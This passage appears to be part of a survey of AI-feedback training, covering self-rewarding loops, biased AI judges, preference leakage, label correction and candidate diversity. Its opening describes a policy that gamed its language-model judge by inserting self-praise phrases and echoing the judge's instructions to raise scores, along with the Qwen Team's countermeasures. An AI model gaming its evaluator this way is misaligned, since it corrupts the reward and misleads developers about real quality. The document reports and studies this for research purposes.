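The Qwen Team also saw a policy exploit its judge, a language model that scored each predicted screen from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factuality and consistency. The policy learned to insert phrases like "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. This raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate. It differs from self-preference, a judge's bias towards its own answers, because the same phrases could have raised any model's scores.

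The Qwen Team made three changes to limit how much the policy could gain by praising its own output. A tenth of the reward came from programs that check whether a prediction is right, which praise does not affect. The team also instructed the judge to require an exact match wherever the output should be fully predictable. Finally, software extracted the predicted screen from the policy's output, so that praise in the policy's reasoning never reached the judge. The team reports that training with the combined reward was stable. It gives examples of the self-praise but does not measure its effect. The examples show that a policy can learn to do this, but they are little evidence of how often it happens.

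In this case the policy and the judge were separate models. If they had been one model, DPO would have tuned it on answers full of self-praise, and it might then have rated such answers higher. No experiment described here tested whether self-praise has this effect.

### What the theoretical guarantees cover

The strongest theoretical case for self-rewarding comes from Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. They prove that repeated rounds can make a model stable even if it starts out unsure of its answers. The result depends on how they define the reward. Nobody asks the model to judge anything. An answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it:

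r(answer) = log π(answer)

Multiplying the old probability by exp(reward/β), as reward tuning does, then gives a new probability proportional to

π(answer)^(1 + 1/β)

At β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. If a model recommends a letter to the landlord 60% of the time and a phone call 40% of the time, the letter's share rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds. At β = 0.1, a single round raises it from 60% to 99%. The training reinforces whatever the model already said most often, without using any information about what people want.

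The main theorem concerns the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. After T rounds with n examples each, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, this share is at most

1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

Here κ measures the starting model's lack of confidence. It is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the probability of the model's top answer. c is the lowest probability of a top answer on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top answer and the next most likely one. The term with κ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues also prove that with a single round, in the worst case, no such method can get the failure rate below roughly √(κ/n). They conclude that repeated rounds make up for a poor starting model.

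The bound supports this conclusion less than the exponential suggests. Since c is the lowest probability in any round, including the start, κ cannot exceed 1/c. The second term in the bracket is therefore never larger than the first, so any number of extra rounds can at most halve the bound.

The bigger limitation is that the theorem only guarantees narrowing. It counts a model as successful if the model puts almost all its probability on one answer, whether or not that answer is any good. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds serve internal consistency and do not fit an outside preference. They also cite experiments in which this kind of reward beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks. That is plausible for mathematics, where a model's most common answer is often correct. On a question of taste, the same process only exaggerates the model's first inclination.

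### Whether traits grow from round to round

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether feedback loops amplify a model's existing tendencies and found that small biases usually did not keep growing. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.

The researchers gave models one of seven traits: a mystical, effusive tone ("bliss"), superstitious optimism ("lucky"), hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, harmful advice ("misalignment") or pessimism about NVIDIA's shares. Each model then produced training data for the next. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait in every generation on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a run as amplification if this score rose at least 15 points above its initial level in the fourth cycle or later.

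In two of the settings, each new model learned by imitating either chat answers or free-form documents. It always started from the original model, so the trait could pass to it only through the data. The traits mostly persisted or faded. With documents, they grew in 12 of 270 runs. With chat answers, the lucky trait grew with 24 initial examples and 30 or 40 answers per cycle, but with 26 initial examples it had almost disappeared by the sixth cycle.

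Even the cases of growth were hard to reproduce. When the team repeated the lucky run ten times with different random choices, the trait never grew as it had before, while sycophancy grew again in five of ten repeats. With more data, traits tended to hold steady, and bliss persisted for 20 cycles without growing. Where a trait did grow, the text often became incoherent, and the luckiest model wrote little except emojis.

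The results were different with DPO, where the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. Traits grew across a wide range of settings, some to an extreme, when the team kept training the latest model, but this growth almost always vanished when it restarted from the original model in each cycle. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and there the trait stopped growing after the second cycle.

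The models that grew more extreme under DPO mostly stayed coherent, although their sentences became shorter. Their branching factor, a measure of how many ways a text could plausibly continue, initially rose along with the trait and fell only in runs where coherence broke down. A model can therefore become more biased without becoming more repetitive, so a developer who checks only for variety could miss the bias.

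These results are reassuring about plain imitation, at least for small datasets and the Qwen3 and Llama 3 models tested. They are weaker evidence about self-rewarding, because no judge chose between the answers. Instead, Roe and colleagues assumed that users always prefer the newest model. With a real judge, a trait would be reinforced this way only if the judge favored it.

Wang and colleagues' fix for converging pairs resembles the setting in which traits grew. It gets most of its contrast from the original model's answers and keeps training the latest model. This keeps the learning signal strong, but it could also strengthen any trait the judge happens to favour, possibly including length. On AlpacaEval, answers were 42% longer than the original model's after four ordinary rounds and 56% longer after two rounds with the fix. This is weak evidence, since the longer answers may also have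 been better, and the team did not test for other traits.

### When self-training helps, stalls or narrows

Whether self-rewarding helps seems to depend most on how well the model judges its own current answers. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B on safety questions and comparing its verdicts with GPT-5's. They reversed some of its correct verdicts to lower the starting agreement. GPT-5 also scored answer quality, which began at 89.9%.

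| Starting agreement with GPT-5 | Change in answer quality after three rounds |
|---|---|
| 84.8% (verdicts unaltered) | +2.3 points |
| 80.6% | +0.3 points |
| About 76% | −6.1 points |
| 72.1% | −13.3 points |
| 17.0% | −78.3 points |

A drop of about 13 points in agreement turned a small gain into a clear loss. To measure the loop's contribution, the team repeated the experiment with a frozen judge. Both versions had the same first update, which lowered quality by about half a point at 72.1% agreement. Over the next two rounds, quality fell by a further 12.8 points when the model kept judging itself and by 0.1 points with the frozen judge. Nearly all the harm came from letting the judge change along with the policy. This is the most direct evidence of a harmful feedback loop in any of these experiments.

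A model can also fail without any tampering. When judging its own answers, the smaller Llama 3.2 3B initially agreed with GPT-5 71.8% of the time, and three ordinary rounds of training cut its answer quality from 88.6% to 45.4%. Three stronger models ended between 90% and 97%. The team then removed part of each update that would have changed the model's verdicts. With this change, the 3B model ended at 84.4%, still below its starting point, and the stronger models' scores fell by at most 0.3 points. The level of agreement at which gains turn into losses differs between models and tasks, so 80% is not a general threshold. Agreement with GPT-5 may also differ from agreement with people, especially where people disagree.

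Stalling is a milder outcome. A model that judges well can still run out of useful pairs as its worst answers catch up with its best. The benchmark gains then shrink, as they did for Wang and colleagues, but the model need not get worse. Reusing old rejected answers or bringing in a better outside judge can restart progress. Restarting from the original weights guards against growing traits and over-optimization but slows change. Keeping the old answers for contrast while continuing to train the latest weights gives the fastest progress but loses that protection.

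Narrowing is harder to attribute to self-training, because models may lose variety before they judge anything. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two lines of models through the same three training stages. One lost its variety mainly in supervised fine-tuning and the other in DPO. The range of meanings shrank while word-level variety held steady or rose, so counting distinct words would have missed the loss. In the self-rewarding experiments, Yuan and colleagues tracked agreement with human rankings and Zhu and colleagues tracked agreement with GPT-5, but neither team reported how the range of answers changed.

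There is still a mathematical reason to expect answers to become less varied when the same standard repeatedly selects them. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) finds that selection by several different preferences can preserve variety, but variety declines quickly when one objective dominates. A self-rewarding model normally applies a single scoring instruction to every answer, so its developer would have to deliberately add competing preferences. For instance, the model could judge the landlord answers once for a reader who wants a short reply and once for a reader who wants every step.

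## Biases that AI judges pass to the models they train

A developer can avoid the risks of self-judging by using a separate, fixed judge. That judge will still make mistakes, and their effect on the trained model depends more on whether they are biased in one direction than on how many there are.

For the landlord question, suppose people prefer the short answer A to the long answer B 60% of the time. One judge reverses the human choice on 20% of pairs at random, so A wins 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56%, of its labels. Another judge is biased toward long answers. It agrees whenever people choose B, but it also picks B on a quarter of the pairs where people choose A. This judge is wrong on only 15% of pairs, yet A wins just 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%, of its labels.

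The judge that makes random mistakes ranks A ahead about 87% of the time with 100 labels and almost always with 1,000. The judge that favors longer answers ranks A ahead about 13% of the time with 100 labels and less than 0.1% of the time with 1,000. Adding labels therefore reduces the effect of random mistakes on the ranking but makes the length-biased judge more likely to get the order wrong. Random mistakes still shrink A's lead from 20 points to 12. But a developer who only checked how often each judge agrees with people would pick the length-biased one.

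### Measuring self-preference

A judge shows self-preference when it rates its own answers higher than their quality warrants. This bias is hard to measure because a good model should often prefer its own answer. If a judge picks its own answer over a weak rival's 90% of the time, it may have written the better answer 90% of the time.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate the credit a judge gives its own worse answers (unearned credit) from the credit it gives its own better ones (recognized merit). Let a be the share of pairs in which the judge's answer is better, u its average probability of voting for itself when its answer is worse, and m the same probability when its answer is better. The gap between how often it votes for itself and how often it should is then

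bias = (1 − a) × u − a × (1 − m)

Suppose the judge wrote the better answer in 70% of pairs. It picks its own answer in 90% of those pairs and in 50% of the rest. The bias is 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.08, or 8 points. This is the share of all pairs in which the judge wrongly picks its own answer (15%) minus the share in which it wrongly rejects it (7%). If the judge also wrongly rejected its own answer in 15% of pairs, the bias would be zero, even though it would still pick its own answer in half the pairs where that answer was worse.

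A judge may vote for its own wrong answer without favouring itself. A model that gets a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it, and may vote for a wrong answer whoever wrote it. To control for this, Roytburg and colleagues took each question on which the judge's answer had lost to a reference answer, replaced the judge's answer with another model's losing answer, and asked the judge to vote again. They counted only the extra votes for the judge's own losing answers as self-preference. They used answer keys and software tests to determine which answers had lost in mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, and other language models for open-ended tasks.

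Most of the judges' apparent self-preference disappeared after controlling for their votes for other models' losing answers. On AlpacaEval's open-ended prompts, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own losing answers an average vote of 39.1%, only 6.8 points more than it gave other models' losing answers. Over 37,448 evaluation pairs, just 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control, and about half of the tests remained statistically significant. When GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo judged news summaries, they backed their own losing summaries 18 to 23 points less often than those of other models.

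Some effects are much larger than the average, mostly in bigger models. On MMLU, the excess was 2.8 points for Qwen2.5 3B, 19.3 points for Qwen2.5 72B, and 23.3 points for Llama 3.3 70B. Strong models get few questions wrong, so the last two figures are based on only 50 and 58 questions.

The control may also remove effects that matter for training. If the replacement answer comes from a model closely related to the judge and has a similar style, the judge may favour both answers for the same reason, and subtracting one vote from the other would hide this. The 90% of apparent bias that the control removes still consists of votes for worse answers, and a policy trained on those votes would learn from them even if favouritism didn't cause them.

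### The same answer before different judges

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compares how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that American physicians had submitted to a clinical search service. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, which were shown in random order without the names of the models that wrote them. The paper measures bias as the average rank the other seven models gave an answer minus the rank given by the model that wrote it.

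All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting wins alone would have missed this bias in the weakest models. Qwen 3.8 27B, for example, ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of competing ones, but the other judges ranked them lower still. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the others, while outside judges placed that answer about second on average. Its bias of 0.97 places is therefore close to the maximum possible, and is little evidence of whether Opus is a fairer judge than the two GPT models.

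The bias did not depend on the judge knowing who wrote each response. It fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, when the team revealed the authors' names for 200 questions. Removing the scoring criteria on a sample of 100 questions left it at 1.26 places. The bias was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, but all eight judges still showed it on average.

These results conflict less with those of Roytburg and colleagues than they appear to, because the two studies measure self-preference differently. Suppose a model wrongly believes that a drug is safe in pregnancy, so it recommends the drug and then approves of its own answer, while outside judges mark the answer down. Ansari and colleagues' measure counts this as self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues' control excludes it if the model also approved of another model's answer with the same mistake. Ansari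 and colleagues' measure seems more relevant to training, because a policy learns from the approval whatever the reason for it. However, it can't show which judge is right. Their blinded physician review was unfinished, so the model may have been right in some cases where the outside judges disagreed with it.

AI judges can also be biased against their own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers from 20 other models to 100 prompts. They paired answers whose scores differed by no more than 0.25 points out of 10, and asked each model to choose between its own answer and a near-equal one. They counted a choice only if the model made it in both presentation orders. As a baseline, they measured how often the model chose a given answer in near-equal pairs written by other models.

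Of the 20 models, 17 had a statistically significant bias, eight towards their own answers and nine against them. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, compared with a baseline of 42%. Llama 3.2 3B, one of the three models without a significant bias, appeared neutral only because its choice nearly always changed with the order of the answers.

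The weak point is the claim that the paired answers were equally good. The two scoring models' ratings of the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than the 0.25 points allowed within a pair. If the scoring models overrated Claude's answers, for example, Claude would appear biased against itself when it correctly chose the alternative. Three human experts sorted deliberately difficult cases into groups of equal quality, and the automatic method agreed with them on 79.8% of pairs. This reasonably supports treating the pairs as roughly equal, but the ratings could still contain errors that favour particular models.

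The effect of self-preference on preference data depends on which models wrote the candidate answers. In self-rewarding training, one model writes all of them. A judge that adds the same bonus to everything it wrote then changes nothing, because Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores. Self-preference has a direct effect when the candidates come from several models, as in UltraFeedback, and the judge is one of them. The judge's own answers then win too often, and the policy learns to imitate them. If the bias is actually toward a certain style, it also affects the data in self-rewarding training, because some of a model's answers are more typical of that style than others.

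### Judges that favour their students

A judge can also favour a different model that learned from it. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways the judge may be related to the model that wrote the training data. They may be the same model, one may have been fine-tuned from the other or trained on its output, or they may belong to the same family, such as the GPT models. In each case, the judge's preferences can pass through the training data to the student model trained on it, and the judge then rewards the student for sharing them.

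To measure this, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. For each set of answers, they fine-tuned separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, starting from versions that had not yet been trained on example answers. They then compared the fine-tuned models in pairs, with GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama as judges.

The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate when its own teacher judges exceeds the average of its win rates under its own teacher and the other student's teacher. Suppose each student wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does. The average is 50%, and 60% is a fifth higher than that, so the leakage score is 20%. This doesn't mean that the judge got 20% of its verdicts wrong.

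With GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers, the preference leakage score was 23.6% for the Mistral students and 27.9% for the Qwen students. If the two students were evenly matched overall, a score of 23.6% would mean that each won about 62% of the time when its own teacher was the judge and 38% when the other teacher was. With Llama and Gemini, the scores were 16.4% and 21.9%. With GPT-4o and Llama, they were only −0.1% and 1.7%, so preference leakage does not always occur. Perhaps those two models prefer similar responses, in which case neither would favor its own student much.

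For Mistral students with GPT-4o and Gemini as the original teachers, the effect weakened as the judge became a more distant relative:

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had learned from the judge, and answered the same prompts again | 19.3% |
| Writer had learned from the judge, and answered new prompts | 22.3% |
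| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The two middle rows of learned writers matter most for feedback loops. The judge's preferences passed with little loss to one model and then to another trained on that model's answers, even when the second set of prompts was new.

In these cases the student imitated text written by the judge or by a model that had learned from it. When Li and colleagues had the teachers supply only preference labels and trained the students with DPO, the score fell to 5.2%. This setup is closer to AI feedback, and the result suggests that labels pass on much less of a judge's preferences than text does, at least in one round. The fine-tuning before DPO used human-written examples, which probably helped lower the score. If a developer trained a student on a judge's text and then on the same judge's labels, the student would get both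 effects.

The judges did not seem to recognize their students, identifying them no better than chance when asked. A small classifier trained for the purpose, however, could tell from the style which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits while keeping the meaning, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. This test used a newer Gemini judge, so its figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Telling a judge to be fair is therefore unlikely to help much. On pairs with human labels, such an instruction left GPT-4's excess errors in favour of its students at about 18 points, whereas adjusting its scores using a separate set of examples cut them to 7.3.

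Leakage also makes progress harder to measure. If the same judge labels the training data and evaluates the student, the student's score will rise partly because it has learned the judge's preferences. A judge from another model family provides a useful check, although the near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama suggest that models from different companies may not be very independent.

### Panels with shared blind spots

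Combining several judges dilutes a bias that only one of them has. Averaging the ranks from all eight medical judges, for example, would have cut the average effect of self-preference on an answer's rank from 1.22 places to about 0.15, because only one of the eight ranks would have come from the model that wrote the answer. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels that span several model families for this reason.

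Taking a majority vote among AI judges doesn't remove the mistakes they share. Suppose three judges each pick the better answer 80% of the time. The majority is right 89.6% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 80% if they always make the same mistakes. If all three pick the worse answer on the same 10% of pairs and their other mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 87% of the time. Adding more judges of this kind brings that figure closer to 90% but never above it, because they are all wrong on the same 10% of pairs.

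How much real judges' errors overlap is the subject of Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They start from the fact that accurate models agree a lot by chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, independently, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Their measure of similarity therefore takes the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

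similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The metric counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probabilities the models give each option as well as their final choices. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and a score of 1 means they always agree.

One study asked nine AI judges to mark free-text answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. It measured how similar each judge was to each model on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Every judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it. Much of this was deserved, since accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. But when the study controlled for accuracy, the link remained significant for all nine judges, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked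 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%).

Preventing a judge from scoring its own answers doesn't remove the bias, because other models' answers can resemble its own. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. The best individual judges are therefore the most likely to miss the same errors, so a developer might improve a panel by replacing one of them with a weaker but less similar judge.

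When Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, the strong models gained more on tasks where the two models differed more. This makes sense because a judge's labels add little new information when it tends to agree with the model being trained, and by this reasoning a model would learn least from its own labels.

None of these experiments labelled preference data with both a panel and a single judge and then trained a policy on each set of labels. There is a good case for using a panel to stop one model from favouring itself or its students. But if all the judges favour the same sort of answer, a panel will give more consistent labels with the same bias, and the judges' agreement may make a developer too confident in the labels.

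### Small stylistic tastes that add up

Even a weak preference shared by judges can have a large effect on the policy. Suppose answers with bullet points win 55% of comparisons when the content is equally good. A reward model that fits this exactly gives bullet points a bonus of log(55/45), or 0.20. A policy that initially uses bullet points half the time and trains against that reward with β = 0.1 will use them (55/45)^10 = 7.4 times as often as not, or 88% of the time. The reward model has learned the judges' preference correctly, but training the policy against the reward exaggerates it.

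The reward model can exaggerate biases too. Suppose it learns that each of five habits, say a sympathetic opening, headings, bullet points, bold type and a closing offer of help, adds 0.20 to an answer's score. If it adds these bonuses together, an answer with all five scores 1.0 above a plain one, and the model predicts that people would prefer it 73% of the time, though perhaps no rater or judge ever compared two such answers. People who slightly like each habit might find the combination tiresome, but at β = 0.1 the policy would use all five habits in almost every answer.

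A reward model can learn a stylistic bias even from a judge that has none. If the better answer in each pair also tends to be longer, length predicts the label, and length is much easier to detect than, for example, the soundness of legal advice. The reward model may learn to rely partly or entirely on length. Correct labels don't prevent this unless the data also include enough pairs in which the better answer is shorter.

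In the medical experiment, Ansari and colleagues found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places, after controlling for question, judge, writer and list position. Some of this preference is surely fair, because a longer medical answer may cover something important that a shorter one omits. Human feedback also lengthened summaries in the Google experiment by Lee and colleagues, almost as much as AI feedback did. AI feedback carries a specific risk because one judge may label an entire dataset. Its small preferences then skew the whole dataset in the same direction, whereas those of a thousand raters may partly cancel out.

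Kim and Choi (2026) found in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that a judge's scores can pass on its preferences to the model being trained, even when those preferences have no visible connection with the task. This happened in some settings, but not in all.

### Correcting AI labels with a human sample

If a judge's errors are systematic, a developer can estimate them on a small sample and subtract them. Xia and colleagues developed a version of this for DPO. People label a small set of pairs, and the judge labels them as well, so that each pair has both labels. The judge alone labels a much larger set. The corrected training error is

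average error on the AI-labelled pairs − average of w × (error with the judge's label − error with the human label)

where the second average runs over the human-labelled pairs. The weight w adjusts for differences between the answers in the two sets, and equals 1 if the same model wrote both.

The judge that favors longer answers shows how the correction works. It prefers A in 45% of 10,000 pairs. On a separate 500 pairs that both the judge and people labeled, it prefers A about 15 points less often than people do. Adding those 15 points to 45% gives 60%, the true figure. The typical sampling error of this estimate is 1.7 points, compared with 2.2 points if the developer had used the 500 human labels alone. The AI labels therefore reduce the error as much as about 360 more human labels would. At the prices Lambert gives for 2026, the AI labels would cost less than $100 and the extra human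 labels at least $360.

A judge reduces the need for human labels more when it disagrees with people less often. In Xia and colleagues' error bound, the part that comes from the human sample is proportional to √(ν/n), where ν is the rate of disagreement and n is the number of human-labelled pairs. If the judge disagrees with people on a quarter of pairs, this part is half as large as it would be at ν = 1, the same reduction as from four times as many human labels. The bound also grows as β, the strength of the penalty on moving away from the starting model, shrinks, so any error left after the correction matters more when the penalty is weak.

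The method needs accurate, independent human labels, and the labelled answers must cover the kinds of answers that the policy now writes. That coverage is hard to maintain in a feedback loop because the policy keeps changing. The weight w is the product of two ratios, one for each answer in the pair. Each ratio is the current model's probability of writing the answer divided by that of the model that wrote the human-labelled answers. If later training makes both answers 20 times as likely, w is 400, and one rater's choice counts as much as 400 choices with a weight of 1. If the policy writes answers that never appear in the human data, reweighting cannot correct the judge's bias on them. That bias may also change if the judge is being trained. A developer who repeats the loop would have to keep collecting human labels to keep the correction valid.

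Xia and colleagues propose a second method that avoids the Bradley-Terry assumption. It directly estimates how often people would prefer the policy's answer to one from the starting model, and corrects that estimate in a similar way. Its advantage is that the main error term multiplies the judge's bias by the error in estimating how likely the old model was to write each answer, so the product is small if either one is small.

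The results are encouraging, but most of the experiments test an easier problem than correcting a real judge's biases. Xia and colleagues took datasets with human preferences, reversed 40% of the labels at random to imitate a judge, and restored the true labels on a fifth of the pairs. For summaries generated with little randomness, the policy trained on this mixture beat reference answers 65.0% of the time, compared with 78.8% for the corrected method and 80.4% for a policy trained entirely on true labels. In dialogue, the figures were 55.3%, 67.1% and 68.0%. GPT-4o-mini decided the winners in both tasks.

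Randomly reversing labels simulates a careless judge rather than one that prefers long answers, because it weakens every preference without favouring any kind of answer. A more realistic experiment used a small Qwen model as the biased judge and a larger one in place of people. The two agreed on 62.4% of pairs, and their disagreements presumably followed some pattern. The win rate was 72.3% with the mixture, 79.1% with the correction and 83.7% with only the larger model's labels. The correction therefore recovered about 60% of the loss, which is probably a better guide to how it would perform in practice than the results with random reversals. No experiment in the paper combined labels from a real judge with labels from real people.

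Even a perfect correction would recover only average opinion. The human part of the training error for a pair depends only on the probability that a person prefers A to B. As in the earlier 60/40 example, that probability is the same whether people choose noisily or are split into two fixed camps.

Correcting the labels can even reduce variety. Suppose a policy starts out writing A and B equally often, and a developer tunes it with β = 0.1. With the uncorrected labels, in which A wins 45% of comparisons, the policy learns to write B 88% of the time. With the corrected labels, in which A wins 60%, it learns to write A 98% of the time. The correction makes the policy favor the more popular answer, as it should, but nearly eliminates the answer that 40% of people prefer.

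A developer could instead estimate the judge's error separately for different groups of raters. The developer would then have to record who gave each human label and collect many more labels. If the 500 labels came equally from ten groups, the sampling error of each group's correction would be about 5 points, compared with 1.6 for the whole sample.

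## Candidate answers that are too alike to reveal what people prefer

A dataset can miss a preference even if humans label every comparison correctly. Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one about giving grief time. If the model offers two secular replies, a rater who wanted a religious reply can only pick the one they mind less. The label accurately records that choice, but the dataset has no record that the rater wanted a religious reply.

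This example comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Meta. Better labelling cannot solve the problem, because in the Bradley-Terry model an answer's score affects the training error only through comparisons that include that answer. If no pair contains a religious reply, every possible score for religious replies fits the data equally well, and the reward model has to extrapolate from secular ones. DPO has the same limitation because it learns only from the differences within a pair. Correcting an AI judge against a human sample doesn't help either if the humans saw the same candidates.

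The missing answer is usually one the model writes rarely rather than never. If a model writes a religious reply 4% of the time, four independent attempts will include at least one religious reply 15% of the time (1 − 0.96⁴). Only about 8% of pairs would contain one religious and one secular reply, and the other 92% would not show which kind people prefer.

### What people chose and what models wrote

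To compare people's preferences with models' answers, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited a representative sample of adults in each country. The survey used 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom" and "Who were the Normans?" Each participant saw 20 of the prompts and chose a favourite from four short answers to each.

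One of the four was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers also had Llama write answers that reflected different values, and picked three by hand: one from each end of a value dimension and one balanced between them. For 70% of the prompts, the dimension was one of two that the social scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey:

- Traditional values emphasise religion, family ties and authority, while secular-rational values emphasise reason and individual choice.
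- Survival values emphasise economic and physical security, while self-expression values emphasise tolerance, the environment and having a say in decisions.

A person's score on each dimension was the average of their choices, where a traditional or survival answer counted as 0, a balanced one as 0.5, and a secular-rational or self-expression one as 1. In every country the scores centred on "balanced", but many people scored clearly to either side. People differed far more within countries than between them, so giving each country its own model would not solve the problem.

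The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer by comparing it with the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models' average scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of human scores were at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions. Models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less consistently. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values.

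The 41% figure probably makes the mismatch look larger than it is. It excludes every choice of the default answer, which participants picked 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India, with the other countries in between. Excluding these choices was reasonable because the default usually leaned the same way as one of the hand-picked answers, which gave that side two of the four options. But 61% is high for one of four answers, and suggests that many people like what models already write.

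Excluding the default answers also leaves few choices per person. A participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or seven on each if the split was even. An American who picked the default 61% of the time would have about three choices left per dimension. Averaging so few choices gives a noisy score, which makes people look more varied than they are. Because human scores centred on "balanced", many of the 59% whom the models missed may be moderates. When the researchers included the default answers, scores shifted towards self-expression, but a sizeable group in every country still leaned towards survival values.

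The study's coverage measure is more relevant to preference data and doesn't depend on these noisy personal averages. Coverage is how often a set of four candidates, about the most raters usually see, includes at least one answer expressing a given value. When models wrote the four answers independently, on average 15% of sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival-oriented one.

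### Why higher temperature did not help

Developers often try to get more varied candidates by raising the temperature, a setting T that makes each word's probability proportional to p^(1/T), where p is its probability at T = 1. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tried temperatures between 0 and 1 and found no consistent gain in coverage. A higher temperature makes word choice more random, but the replies can still express the same values, such as a secular outlook.

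*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) shows how strongly a tuned model can favour one option. GPT-4o was told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. On some tasks like this, the log-probability of the model's top option was more than 14 above that of the next. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17. The service allows at most 2, at which the second option would still appear less than once in a thousand calls.

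When Jang and colleagues asked the same model for the whole distribution in a single call, its description misplaced an average of only 3% of the probability across five tasks. For every prompt that asked for one draw at a time, the figure was at least 43%. These tasks had short, fixed options, so they are only an analogy for whole replies to a bereaved user, but they suggest that a model may be able to list answers that it almost never gives when asked for just one.

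Zhang, Milli and colleagues brought out those answers by asking a model for four answers "that represent diverse values" in a single response, without naming any values. The model wrote each answer with the earlier ones in its context, so one secular answer made another less likely. They call this negatively correlated sampling. Average coverage rose from 15% to 60% for traditional answers and from 30% to 53% for survival-oriented ones. A model that wrote traditional answers 4% of the time would need 23 independent attempts to reach 60% coverage.

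GPT-4o's classifications matched the researchers' own labels on 80 to 91% of the hand-picked comparisons, depending on the language and the dimension. Misclassifications inflate coverage more when candidates are varied. If GPT-4o wrongly called 10% of answers traditional, four near-copies would tend to get the same label, so false coverage would be about 10%. With four distinct answers, it could reach 34%. Errors could therefore explain some of the rise to 60%, but probably not most of it.

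### What varied candidates did for training

The next experiment tested whether better coverage also changes what a model learns. It used prompts from PRISM, a public preference dataset, and compared three kinds of candidate answers: independent answers from Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated answers from Llama alone. GPT-4o simulated a user who always prefers one value and picked the best answer from each group of four.

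The researchers tried four ways of teaching that preference to a model. Besides supervised fine-tuning and DPO, they used prompt steering, which put ten example choices in the prompt, and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewarded answers GPT-4o thought closer to the target value. GPT-4o then compared the result with the original model, so a win rate of 50% means no change. These are the win rates for Llama 3.3 70B after DPO:

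| Target value | Independent answers, one model | Independent answers, 21 models | Negatively correlated answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

Using 21 models was barely better than using one, because the models have similar leanings. Varied candidates also helped with secular-rational and self-expression values, even though models already favour them, because a preference for a secular reply can only show when there is a religious one to reject. Without such contrasts, many labels were probably close to random, since the procedure chose arbitrarily when no candidate stood out as the most traditional.

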